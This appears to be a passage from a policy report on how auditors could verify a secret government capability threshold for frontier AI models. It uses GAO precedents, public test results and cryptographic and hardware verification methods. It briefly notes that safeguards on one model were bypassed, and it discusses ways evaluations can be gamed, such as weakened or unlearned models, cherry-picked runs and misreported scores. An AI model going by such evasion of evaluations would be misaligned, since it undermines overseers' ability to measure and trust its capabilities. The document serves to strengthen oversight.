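GAO also found flaws in the exercises that could make a plant's defences look stronger than they were. During a safety check, an employee made gestures that might have told the guards which equipment the attackers would target. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers getting into position. Attacks tended to begin soon after the agreed start time. At one plant, volunteers without a security background observed the participants for the NRC.

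These are faults of elicitation, because a predictable mock attack makes a plant look safer than it is, just as a weak attempt to draw out an AI model's capabilities makes the model look less dangerous. The auditors noticed several of these faults only because they were on site. The gestures might not have appeared in a file recording the plant's score.

### Chemical plants and a protected scoring method

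The Department of Homeland Security regulates chemical plants in two stages. It first publishes a list of 322 chemicals and the quantity of each at which a plant must report to the department, much as a compute threshold picks out AI models without testing them. It then scores the plants by a method whose details it keeps confidential, and sorts the high-risk ones into four tiers with different security requirements. By 2013 it had assigned about 3,500 plants to tiers.

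GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) outlines the method. The score is supposed to combine how much harm an attack would do, how likely an attempt is and how likely it is to succeed. The department used one model for chemicals that terrorists might release on site, another for those they might steal and use elsewhere, and a third for those they might mix with water to produce a toxic gas. GAO compared these models with the programme's own regulation, the national plan for protecting infrastructure and the National Academy of Sciences' advice on modelling risk.

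The scores were based mainly on how many people an attack might hurt. They left out economic damage, although the regulation and the national plan both called for including it, and they did not account for how vulnerable each plant was. This criticism holds wherever the department drew the lines between tiers, so GAO could publish it without disclosing those lines. It does not show that any particular plant was in the wrong tier, and the methods GAO summarises do not include re-scoring individual plants.

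The department agreed to revise the method and have outside experts review it. HSToday, a homeland-security news site, later reported that the department had made most of the changes and had begun checking the information plants submitted about themselves. A plant that understates its stocks can get a low score from even a perfect formula until officials check that information. An AI developer could similarly give auditors an early or weakened version of its model.

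GAO's review took about six months, but it came five years into the programme. Members of Congress had become concerned when someone leaked a memorandum by the programme's director in 2011, which described staff without the right skills and an inspection process that officials had not yet developed. The department spent about $442 million on the programme from 2007 to 2012. GAO estimated that reviewing the remaining security plans, roughly 3,120 of them, would take another seven to nine years.

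### Ten conditions for Secure Flight

Under the Secure Flight programme, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over from airlines the job of checking passengers against terrorist watch lists. The system compares details such as name and date of birth and gives each possible match a score. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) explains that TSA chooses the score above which the system flags a passenger, and that a threshold of 95 would produce fewer matches than one of 85. The report uses these numbers as an illustration and does not give TSA's actual threshold.

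In the department's 2005 appropriations act, passed in 2004, Congress had set ten conditions that the programme had to meet before it went beyond testing. They covered mistaken matches, a way for passengers to complain, the accuracy of the search tools, privacy, protection from hackers and the quality of the cost estimate, among other things. The Secretary of Homeland Security had to certify that the programme met all ten, and GAO had to keep reviewing it until it did.

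In March 2005, GAO reported that TSA had not finished important documents for Secure Flight or tested the system under heavy load. In September 2008 the department certified that it had satisfied all ten conditions, but GAO told congressional staff in January 2009 that TSA had generally not achieved five. By late that month, according to GAO, TSA had achieved six, with three more depending on planned work. By April it had achieved nine. Nextgov's *GAO on board with Secure Flight plans* (2010) reported a year later that TSA had generally achieved all ten.

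The official certification was premature, and only people with access to the programme's records could have established that. The auditors could update their ratings within weeks because they already knew the system and TSA kept sending new evidence. TSA made some of its progress after seeing GAO's draft report. But the ten conditions did not cover whether the people on the watch lists were dangerous, so a system could meet all ten while accurately matching passengers to a bad list.

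### The findings by audit question

| Programme | Cost question | Adequacy question | Application question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department threat (2004) | Weekly cost of extra measures; no reliable total | Threat below the intelligence estimate at most sites, partly for lack of money | Sites unsure which threat applied; extra measures mostly untested |
| NRC threat (2006) | Industry's total of over $1.2 billion | Changes after industry objections; no agreed criteria for removing weapons | 20 of 65 sites inspected; faults in the mock attacks |
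| Chemical tiers (2013) | The department's own spending, about $442 million | Score left out economic damage and vulnerability | No re-scoring of plants in the methods described; years of plans waiting |
| Secure Flight (2005–2010) | Cost estimate still incomplete in April 2009 | Accuracy of matching assessed, but not who belonged on the lists | Official certification contradicted |

GAO could comment on the adequacy of the secret criterion in each of the first three audits because it had something to compare the criterion with. It had a second secret document at the Energy Department, the staff's earlier drafts at the NRC, and a set of public standards at the chemical programme. An AI auditor would need an equivalent, such as an intelligence assessment of what criminals could do with a model at a given level of skill. Nobody has said publicly whether the NSA has one.

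GAO's way of publishing also worked. It wrote a classified version of each nuclear report and released a public one ten or eleven weeks after the audited agency had commented on the classified draft. The NRC asked GAO to remove some sensitive passages from the public draft, but GAO described the public version as substantially the same as the classified one apart from details about the threat and plant security. *Nuclear Power* (Wells, 2006) presented the NRC findings in public testimony on the day the public report was released, as GAO had done with the Energy Department report.

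### Where the comparison with AI breaks

The NRC revised its design basis threat only twice between the late 1970s and 2003, so GAO could spend 14 months on its audit and still describe the threat that plants had to meet. If the computing power used to train frontier models doubles every six months, it grows about fivefold in 14 months, and an audit that long would describe a test of models that developers had already replaced. Secure Flight is a better precedent for the pace of AI audits, because GAO stayed with the programme for years and could reassess it quickly.

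Private companies own covered AI models, as they do most of the power plants and chemical plants that GAO studied. But a power plant needs the NRC's licence to operate, so its owner can't refuse an inspection. GAO's auditors could choose which plants to visit and interview guards without their managers present. Executive Order 14409 creates no licence, and a developer that dislikes an audit can decline to submit its next model. GAO might then have the NSA's record of a test but no way to examine the model.

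The NSA may also resist more than the other agencies did, because none of them is mainly an intelligence agency and GAO's right of access is weaker where intelligence is involved. The Energy Department audit is somewhat encouraging, because GAO read the Postulated Threat, which was mainly the work of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and discussed it with that agency's staff.

Finding auditors who can judge an AI test is a harder problem. GAO took its own security specialists to the power plants, but it mostly relied on watching the NRC test the plants' defences and ran no tests of its own. At one plant, the specialists noticed that curtains blocked the view from a guard post and that video equipment stood in front of several gun ports. If a tester had given an AI model the wrong tools, an auditor reading the log might see only a failed attack, and would probably have to run the test again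 with better tools to find out why. GAO's covert tests of AI platforms in 2026 suggest that it has some staff who can get results from a model, though only in a few trials.

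## What outsiders can infer from public tests and government actions

An auditor who can't see the NSA's test can still compare how the government treats each model with that model's public test results. If officials restrict a model, the cutoff is presumably no higher than that model's score. If they don't restrict a model, the cutoff is presumably above its score. With enough restricted and unrestricted models, the auditor could narrow the cutoff to a small range.

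Outsiders can infer very little about the threshold from three events in the summer of 2026: the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's submission of its Astra model for review. This is mainly because no official has publicly linked any of them to the threshold.

### How to bracket a cutoff

Take the forty practice networks again, with invented scores. Three models that broke into 12, 15 and 18 networks went on sale without any government action. Officials restricted two others, which scored 23 and 31. If the public scores match the secret ones, then

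highest unrestricted score < *c* ≤ lowest restricted score,

so the cutoff *c* is somewhere from 19 to 23. Only the two models nearest the cutoff matter. The model that scored 31 adds nothing, and if it were the only restricted model, the auditor would know only that the cutoff was 31 or lower.

Now suppose officials also restrict a model that scored 16. The cutoff would have to be at most 16 and also at least 19, which is impossible, so the auditor must have assumed something false. The method assumes that:

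- the cutoff stayed the same for every model in the comparison;
- the auditor knows which models officials designated;
- officials acted because of the score, without a political or commercial motive;
- the public test puts models in the same order as the secret one.

Outsiders can't tell from a contradiction which assumption failed. Consistent results don't prove the assumptions either, because officials could produce the same pattern just by restricting the best-known models.

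### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about this (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

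On 12 June the government told Anthropic by phone that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said officials gave no further details. Anthropic refused. That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he gave no reason for the restriction but cited export-control laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

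On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available to the public again the next day.

This case gives contradictory evidence for bracketing, because officials restricted a model in June and let the public use it in July, although the underlying model was the same. By July, the model had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company had also promised to work with the government on future releases. If officials applied the threshold to the model with its safeguards on, that might explain why they lifted the controls, but not why Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, came back first while Fable stayed blocked, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*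 (2026) reported.

The sequence makes more sense if officials cared about who would use the model as well as what it could do. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) sees a general shift toward regulators asking who should have access to a model and for what purposes. Officials may worry less about a dangerous tool limited to 100 approved institutions than about a safer one that anybody can use. Semafor also reports American concern, which no hacking score would measure, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

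It is unclear which ability alarmed the government. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws that Fable had identified in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its older and smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it gets some support from Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised an open letter against the controls. In the interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), he defended the letter's claim that models of this class are not uniquely good at finding flaws, though he thought Mythos was probably the best.

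If the ability described in Amazon's report was enough for a restriction, the cutoff would be so low that it would cover many models already on sale. Officials may instead have feared what else the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards, in which case the relevant ability was what the model could do without them. These readings give very different upper bounds on the cutoff, and no public evidence shows which is right.

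### GPT-5.6 and Astra

On 26 June, the day Mythos came back, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI announced that it was limiting the release at the government's request, which came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The two offices intervened because they expected the model to have "Mythos-like" capability, according to an Axios report summarised in Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*. Gold (2026) reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that, according to a source, OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos.

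This looks more like a capability threshold than the Anthropic case does, since officials restricted a model because it seemed as capable as one they had already restricted. But comparing a model with a rival's doesn't give a score for the threshold, which could lie anywhere below the capability of the two models. To locate it, an auditor would need to find a slightly weaker model that officials had considered and let through.

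Astra is the only one of the three cases that came after the White House finished its framework. But a developer can submit a model because it doesn't know whether the model is covered, so OpenAI's submission doesn't show that the NSA designated Astra.

### No official link to the classified threshold

The June restrictions probably could not have depended on the classified threshold, because it doesn't seem to have existed yet. The order gave officials until 1 August to set it. Gold reported on 26 June that the framework for reviews had not been established, and in July the law firm Paul, Weiss still described the benchmarks as "yet-to-be-developed".

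The Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers against Anthropic. Four U.S. House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that they understood his letter to be an "is informed" notice, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company. They asked what technical evaluations it was based on and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard.

OpenAI came closer to linking the limited release to the order. Fortune quotes the company as calling the release a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on the order's framework, which suggests a stopgap until the framework was ready. Journalists interpreted the connection differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* said the request "likely stems" from the order, while The Next Web called the government's access list "a step beyond" it.

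In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements on the "Covered Models", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). He was probably using the term as shorthand for the models that needed an export licence, though it is easy to confuse with the order's "covered frontier models".

ONCD's index of withheld records is more suggestive. It lists messages about "a covered model," including a Commerce Department letter that could be Lutnick's, because his had an annex naming the institutions that could use Mythos. Some of the emails could be the approvals of GPT-5.6's first customers. If either guess is right, then by October the White House was describing at least one of the June models as covered. That would be the closest thing to an official designation in the public record. It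 would still not show that the model had scored above the NSA's cutoff, since officials approved these partners weeks before the test was due.

Cybersecurity News reports that NSA reviewers were among those who raised concerns about Fable and Mythos in June, but other accounts trace the warnings to Amazon and other companies. Even if the NSA was involved, the reported concern was that people could bypass the safeguards, not that the models had reached a particular score. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer.

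### How the assumptions hold up

The government's requirements changed in June. White House officials first told WIRED that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could get round the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Two weeks later, as Lau and colleagues recount, the government accepted much less. Dean Ball, who drafted the administration's AI Action Plan, complained that its approval requirements "change constantly". He was about to join OpenAI, so he had an interest in the matter, but the sequence of events supports him. The formal threshold may be steadier, although the "state-of-the-art" condition that Axios reported would make it rise as models improve. An auditor should therefore compare only models from the same few months, which leaves very few to compare.

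The auditor also doesn't know which models officials have designated. From outside, a covered model that goes on public sale after an undisclosed review looks the same as one that scored below the cutoff or one that the developer never submitted. *The Once And Future Fable #4*, a June post by the blogger thezvi, relayed a New York Times report that Meta was the only large American developer that had not yet agreed to voluntary reviews. An auditor could not have inferred anything about the cutoff from a free release by Meta at that time. Open models are reportedly excluded, so an auditor can't use their releases either. Without a list of designations, an auditor has almost no reliable lower bounds on the cutoff.

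Politics may have influenced the Anthropic case. In February the President had ordered agencies to stop using the company's products after it sought limits on military uses of its models, and the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that in August a judge struck down one version of that label for violating Anthropic's constitutional rights, while an appeals court upheld another in September. Those rulings did not concern the export controls, but The Decoder considers the dispute a likely factor in the decision to impose them. However, the White House also restricted a model from OpenAI, which had made a deal with the Pentagon, although it sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the companies' politics from that of their models.

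Developers also restrict models for their own reasons. Anthropic released the earlier Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners in April, before the order existed. It cited the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, but a developer may also limit a release because it is short of computing power or wants publicity. Stamos thinks Anthropic played up Mythos as far beyond every other model. An auditor who mistook a developer's own restriction for a government one would get a false upper bound on the secret threshold.

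The June cases are more useful for estimating cost. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and OpenAI's Sam Altman hoped for a broader release of GPT-5.6 after a couple of weeks. Both periods are shorter than the 30 days assumed in the earlier invented example. An 18-day delay would reduce that developer's lost sales from about $20.5 million to $12.3 million. June had two restricted releases if each model counts once, or five if the three versions of GPT-5.6 and the two products built on one model, Mythos and Fable, count separately.

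### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute has published results that could serve as a proxy for the secret scores. Its testers gave each model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, and counted how often it completed the whole attack.

| Model | Complete attacks | Exact 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
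| Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Later checkpoint of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

A model's true success rate is the share of attacks it would complete if the testers could repeat the run indefinitely under the same conditions. The intervals are wide because ten runs is a small sample. A model with a true rate of 7 percent would complete three or more attacks in only about one in 40 ten-run tests, and a model with a true rate of 65 percent would complete three or fewer about as rarely. A score of three is reasonably compatible with any rate between those two.

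The later checkpoint, a version saved further on in development, succeeded six times, twice as often as the first. The two intervals overlap, but results can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap a little. A better check is to suppose that the versions were equally capable and that the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs. A split at least as uneven as six to three would then happen about 37 percent of the time. The later version may well be better, but these runs don't establish it.

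Suppose a government designates any model that completes at least five of ten attacks. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would still reach five about 15 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 60 percent would fall short about 17 percent of the time. If three developers each submitted a model with a true rate of 30 percent, there would be about a 39 percent chance that at least one would be designated. If only one were, its developer would have good reason to complain that its rivals' models were just as capable, even though the officials had followed their procedure exactly.

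More runs help much more when the model's true success rate is far from the cutoff than when it is close. If the rule is still success in half the runs, the model with a true rate of 30 percent passes 5 percent of the time with 20 runs and less than 1 percent with 40. A model with a true rate of 45 percent has about an even chance of passing with ten runs and still passes about 18 percent of the time with 100. Sampling error affects a classified test as much as a public one, so an auditor with access should ask how many runs the NSA allows and how it handles close results.

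The result also depends on how testers turn runs into a score. If one complete attack in ten tries were enough for a designation, a model with a true success rate of 30 percent would meet that bar 97 percent of the time, and all three models in the table would be covered.

These results can't bracket the government's threshold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both completed three attacks, but Anthropic restricted the first and OpenAI sold the second widely. The simplest explanation is that neither company was applying the government's threshold. Sampling error could also hide a real difference, since true success rates of 55 percent for one model and 15 percent for the other would both fit the results. Both models are also predecessors of the ones restricted in June. Even if Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, these results don't show how much higher it would score, so its restriction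 doesn't set an upper bound for the threshold on this scale.

OpenAI's risk classification is another possible substitute. The company rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its published safety framework. This is stronger evidence of ability than an outsider's few runs, because a developer knows its model well and can test it without safeguards. But the classification is a judgement by a company that may want to seem cautious or to advertise a powerful product. It is also meant for deciding which precautions OpenAI takes, and the NSA could have set its cutoff much lower.

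If the NSA has designated any model under the framework, Astra is a likely candidate, because it is a leading closed model that its own developer considers a critical cyber risk. Confirmation would tell outsiders little about where the threshold is, because almost any cutoff would lie below one of the strongest models available.

### Why public and secret scores may differ

Public testers usually get the same product as customers. The government may get the model before release, with its safeguards removed and the developer's staff available to help. Anthropic has promised to give designated government partners early access to models and their safeguards, and to make its technical staff available during testing.

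A public score can mislead outsiders about a model's capabilities, as Fable's case shows. Stamos explained that Anthropic had trained Fable to refuse offensive tasks and put a classifier in front of it. Since July, whenever the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's system has notified the user and sent the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A tester who ignored the notices might attribute Opus's answers to Fable. Anthropic also deliberately blocks many harmless requests and says the new classifier does so more often. Fable's score on a public hacking test could therefore have fallen on 1 July without any change in the underlying model.

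Test scores also depend on how much effort a model is allowed to use. OpenAI introduced a "max" mode for GPT-5.6 that gives the model more time to reason, and planned an "ultra" mode that splits a task among several agents. A public test of the ordinary mode and a classified test of "ultra" could both be accurate and still give quite different scores.

These differences would do little harm if they raised every model's secret score by the same amount, because the auditor would misjudge the cutoff but still rank the models correctly. Suppose instead that, on the forty networks, a heavily safeguarded model scores 12 in public and 27 in secret, while a lightly safeguarded one scores 15 and 18. With a secret cutoff of 20, officials correctly designate the first model and not the second. An outsider who sees only the public scores will think officials restricted the weaker model and left the stronger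 one alone, and may accuse them of favouritism.

The tasks may differ too. The British range tests whether a model can complete a long attack on a simulated network. The NSA might care more about finding unknown flaws in widely used software, or about attacks on industrial equipment. A model that outperforms another on the British range could do worse on those tasks.

### Tests of hazardous knowledge

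Public tests also exist for dangers that would be hard to test directly. The best-known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its designers asked about knowledge close to dangerous work or a step towards it, and left out the most sensitive details so that they could publish the questions.

A test with many questions has little sampling error, but it measures a model's knowledge and can't replace even a rough measure of its ability to carry out an attack. A score of 80 percent on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with nearly 30 points for a success rate based on three completed attacks in ten. However, a model may know how a type of software flaw works and still be unable to find one in an unfamiliar program, write the code to exploit it and recover when the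 first attempt fails.

A low score is somewhat more informative than a high one, because a model that lacks the background knowledge is less likely to manage the practical work unaided. But the tester has to check that the score isn't low because the model refused to answer, and a model with internet access could look up what it doesn't know. Developers can also train a model to forget the material in a published test, which lowers the score without necessarily removing related skills. If most leading models already score near the top, the test can't separate those above a government's cutoff from those below it.

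Such a test could still help to screen models cheaply or track one developer's models over time. Before it could replace the NSA's score, someone with access to the classified results would have to run both tests on the same models and check that they rank the models similarly, particularly near the cutoff.

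## Technical methods for checking a result without revealing the test

The developer in the earlier example, whose model broke into 23 of 40 practice networks when the cutoff was 20, can't learn much about the secret test from public scores. It may suspect that officials lowered the cutoff after seeing its result, that its rival took an easier test, or that somebody misreported the score. The NSA could let outsiders check each of these suspicions without showing them the tasks. The methods come from cryptography, computer hardware and nuclear arms control. Some cost almost nothing, while others have only worked on models far smaller than the ones the NSA tests.

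### Committing to a cutoff in advance

A hash function is a program that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one digit produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from its hash or to find two files that share one. An agency can therefore make what cryptographers call a commitment. It publishes the hash of a secret document now and can prove later that it hasn't changed the document.

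The NSA would take these steps:

1. Before testing any model, it writes down the cutoff, the tasks and the testing instructions.
2. It adds a long random number, called a salt, and hashes everything together.
3. It publishes the hash with a date, for example in the Federal Register.
4. It tests models and makes its designations.
5. Later, it gives the document and the salt to an auditor, who hashes them and compares the result with the published string.

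The salt is essential when a secret has few possible values. Suppose the NSA hashed only the cutoff, as a whole percentage from 0 to 100. An outsider with a laptop could hash all 101 possible values in well under a second and find the one that matched the published string. With a random 256-bit salt, each cutoff has 2^256 possible versions, or about 10^77, too many for any computer to try. Hashing the cutoff together with the tasks would also hide it from the public, but not from a contractor who had seen the tasks and could try all 101 cutoffs. The NSA must keep the salt secret until it opens the commitment, and should use a new one each time, because with the same salt an unchanged document would produce the same hash.

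If the strings match, the auditor knows that officials had already set the same cutoff when they published the hash. The White House's index of withheld records lists messages about a covered model from five weeks before the date on the framework, and a dated hash would have shown anyone whether officials had fixed a cutoff by then. GAO could open the commitment in a secure room and report only whether it matched, so the public wouldn't have to see the cutoff. If the NSA committed to the cutoff and the tasks separately, it could reveal one without the other.

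A commitment doesn't prove that officials followed the document. They could commit to a cutoff of 20 and still designate a model that scored 15. They could also publish five commitments with different cutoffs and later open whichever one suited them, unless a rule made each numbered commitment replace the one before. The NSA could also refuse to open a commitment, so an auditor would still need a legal right to demand the salt. If the cutoff rises as models improve, the NSA would have to publish a new hash each time, so the public would at least learn how often the cutoff changes.

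### Public questions with hidden answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a test with hashed answers so that anyone can take it. Experts on a dangerous subject write questions and send them to an auditor with hashes of the correct answers. The auditor passes each question to the other experts, who also return only hashes of their answers, so the auditor never sees an answer itself. The auditor keeps the questions that enough experts answered and on which their hashes agree, then publishes them in plain text with the hashed answers. A developer can put the questions to its model, hash the model's replies and count the matches.

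This method also uses a salt, but the salt is the question, which is public. It stops attackers from using one precomputed list of hashes on every question, but it doesn't protect an answer they can guess. Bricman therefore recommends a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per attempt on one core of a consumer processor. An attacker could still find a number from 0 to 100 within 101 minutes, and a "yes" or "no" within two. Trying 10,000 chemical names would take about a week, or less than two hours with 100 cores, and the attacker could use a language model to put the most likely names first. The answers therefore need to be hard to guess. They also need to be unambiguous, since a single different character produces a different hash.

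Hacking tests could meet this requirement better than chemistry questions. In hacking contests, organisers often plant a secret string on the target machine, and a contestant proves entry by reporting it. The string can be long and random, so nobody could guess it from its hash. But for outsiders to take the test, the NSA would have to publish the practice network, including the flaws it considers worth testing for.

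A developer can use a hashmark to score its own model, but others can't use the published hashes to check the score it reports. It could claim a lower score than the model achieved, or a perfect one. The questions may also draw attention to a dangerous subject. Bricman suggests mixing in many harmless ones as decoys, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10 percent of the questions cover the dangerous subject, a model could score 90 percent while missing all of them, or 10 percent while answering them all correctly. The proposal includes no experiment, so nobody has shown how well it would work with real experts.

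### Sequestered test sets

The simplest way to protect a test is to keep it on the tester's own computers and have developers bring their models to it. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, launched a "sequestered testbed environment" in which developers volunteer models for testing on data they haven't seen (NIST, 2026). Researchers and other experts can contribute datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

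Keeping a test secret makes it unlikely that a model scored well because the answers were in its training data, but it gives outsiders no evidence that the tester ran the test properly or reported the right score. Repeated use can also make the test less secret. A developer that submits two versions of a model and sees which scores higher learns something about what raises the score, so the tester has to limit submissions or replace the items from time to time. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there, where the developer could record them. The high-security environment reported for the American framework would reduce this risk if the government controls it.

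NIST's testbed is useful as evidence that a civilian agency can offer developers a test while withholding the test data. It can't be used to check the NSA's scores, because its first three tasks, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

An auditor might also be able to query the test data without receiving it. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, whose software PySyft lets researchers analyse data that they can neither see nor copy, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. A GAO analyst could use such software to ask how many of the NSA's 400 test runs ended because a practice network crashed, and receive only the number. That number would be unreliable if the NSA had loaded an edited log.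 To rule that out, the NSA could commit to the hash of each log on the day of the run.

### Audits inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that runs a program in isolation, keeps its memory encrypted and certifies which program it ran. The machine's owner can switch it off but, if the hardware works as intended, can't look inside or change the result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this hardware to test a model while keeping the model secret from the auditor and the test secret from the developer.

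The environment, also called an enclave, starts from a published program and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that ties the key to that program. The developer checks the signature and sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor does the same with the test tasks and scoring code. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, along with a signed certificate containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test. The certificate goes into a public log. Customers can later demand a certificate that the model answering them has the same hash as the tested model.

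This would help with the developer's complaint about its rival. If the log showed the same test hash beside both models, both had faced the same tasks, with the same number of attempts and the same tools. If officials wanted to hide the scores, the code could contain the cutoff and release only "covered" or "not covered". The file would then need a salt, because anyone who knew the rest of it could otherwise try every cutoff until the hash matched. The log would not include a rival that never submitted its model or a test that the NSA ran outside the enclave.

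For their prototype, Schnabl and colleagues rented enclaves from Amazon and tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The table compares the enclave with a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for running AI models.

| Measure | Enclave | Ordinary GPU |
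|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |

Testing in the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as ordinary testing on a GPU. Using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU made testing about 22 times as expensive, and the enclave roughly doubled that. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version built on GPUs with the same security features to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary testing, but they haven't built one.

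Time would be a bigger problem than money for a hacking test. Suppose a model produces a million tokens in one attempt at a practice network. At the prototype's speed, that attempt would take a little over six days and cost $58. Ten attempts at each of forty networks would cost about $23,000, but would need 84 enclaves running at once to finish within the 30 days that the order allows. The prototype's model is also far smaller than the ones the government wants to test. A leading model has to be spread over many GPUs, and the secure GPUs available to the researchers in 2025 did not support this.

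The team had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory, which can make a model look less capable than the version on sale. Part of the drop in accuracy may have been due to formatting, since the compressed model's score rises to 57.4 percent when answers the scoring program couldn't read are excluded. The enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally good at hacking. On the forty networks, a loss of seven percentage points would mean about three fewer successes, enough to take a score of 22 below the cutoff of 20.

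Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. Running the test on two companies' systems would make a false result harder to produce, but a break in either system could then expose both the model and the tasks. The NSA might accept this risk for ordinary practice networks but refuse to put its most sensitive exploits into an enclave.

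### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A zkSNARK is a very short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the person who made it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies these proofs to test scores.

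The developer first converts the model into a long list of equations that hold only if the computer has run the model correctly. It uses these equations to generate a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them. It then runs the model on the test in the usual way. For each question, it produces a proof that the answer came from a model whose weights (parameters) match a published hash. Finally, it bundles the proofs together, or makes one more proof that covers the total score and hides the individual answers. Anyone with the small key can check the result without seeing the weights or relying on a hardware company to vouch for it.

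Producing a proof takes far more computation than checking one. The largest language model for which South and colleagues report proving times had 250,000 parameters. A single proof for that model took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and needed a 219-gigabyte key, while checking it took less than three seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes, so producing proofs for 500 multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers would take about 16 days on one machine. The work can be split among several machines, but the total computation stays the same.

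The Llama model in the enclave prototype has 32,000 times as many parameters. If proving time grew in proportion, which is only roughly true, proving one of its tokens with the 2024 software would take almost three years. Faster software would shorten this, but South and colleagues themselves describe the system as too limited for frontier models. A year later, Schnabl and colleagues called it orders of magnitude slower than other approaches.

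The prover can keep the test secret as well as the model by hiding the questions and answers and publishing only a hash of the test. A regulator could then keep a private benchmark as a standard for everyone. A single score on an unseen test means nothing to the public, as the paper acknowledges. It becomes informative when two models have proofs for the same hash. But whoever makes the proof needs both the model's weights and the test tasks. A zero-knowledge proof would hide both from the public, but the NSA and the developer would still have to settle which of them gives its secret to the other.

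A hacking test adds another difficulty because the model types commands into a practice network and uses the network's responses to choose what to try next. A complete proof would have to cover the network's behaviour as well as the model's. South and colleagues encounter a milder form of this problem with programming tests, where a proof that keeps the model's code secret would also have to show that the code ran and gave the right output.

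Somebody could run the test 100 times and keep only the ten results they liked best, and neither a proof nor an enclave certificate would reveal it. To prevent this, the tester could number the runs in advance and commit to the random choices in each one. An auditor would then notice if a run was missing.

South and colleagues also suggest proving only a few results, chosen after the model has produced them. A provider that doesn't know which answers it will have to prove has a reason to be honest about all of them. The same idea is an important part of a scheme that physicists designed for nuclear weapons.

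### How to inspect a warhead without seeing it

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads. An inspector has to confirm that the objects entering the dismantling plant are real warheads, but the country that owns them can't let the inspector learn how they work. The older solution is to measure each object with an instrument that shows only a green or a red light. The inspector may worry that the owner has rigged the instrument, and the owner may worry that the inspector has bugged it.

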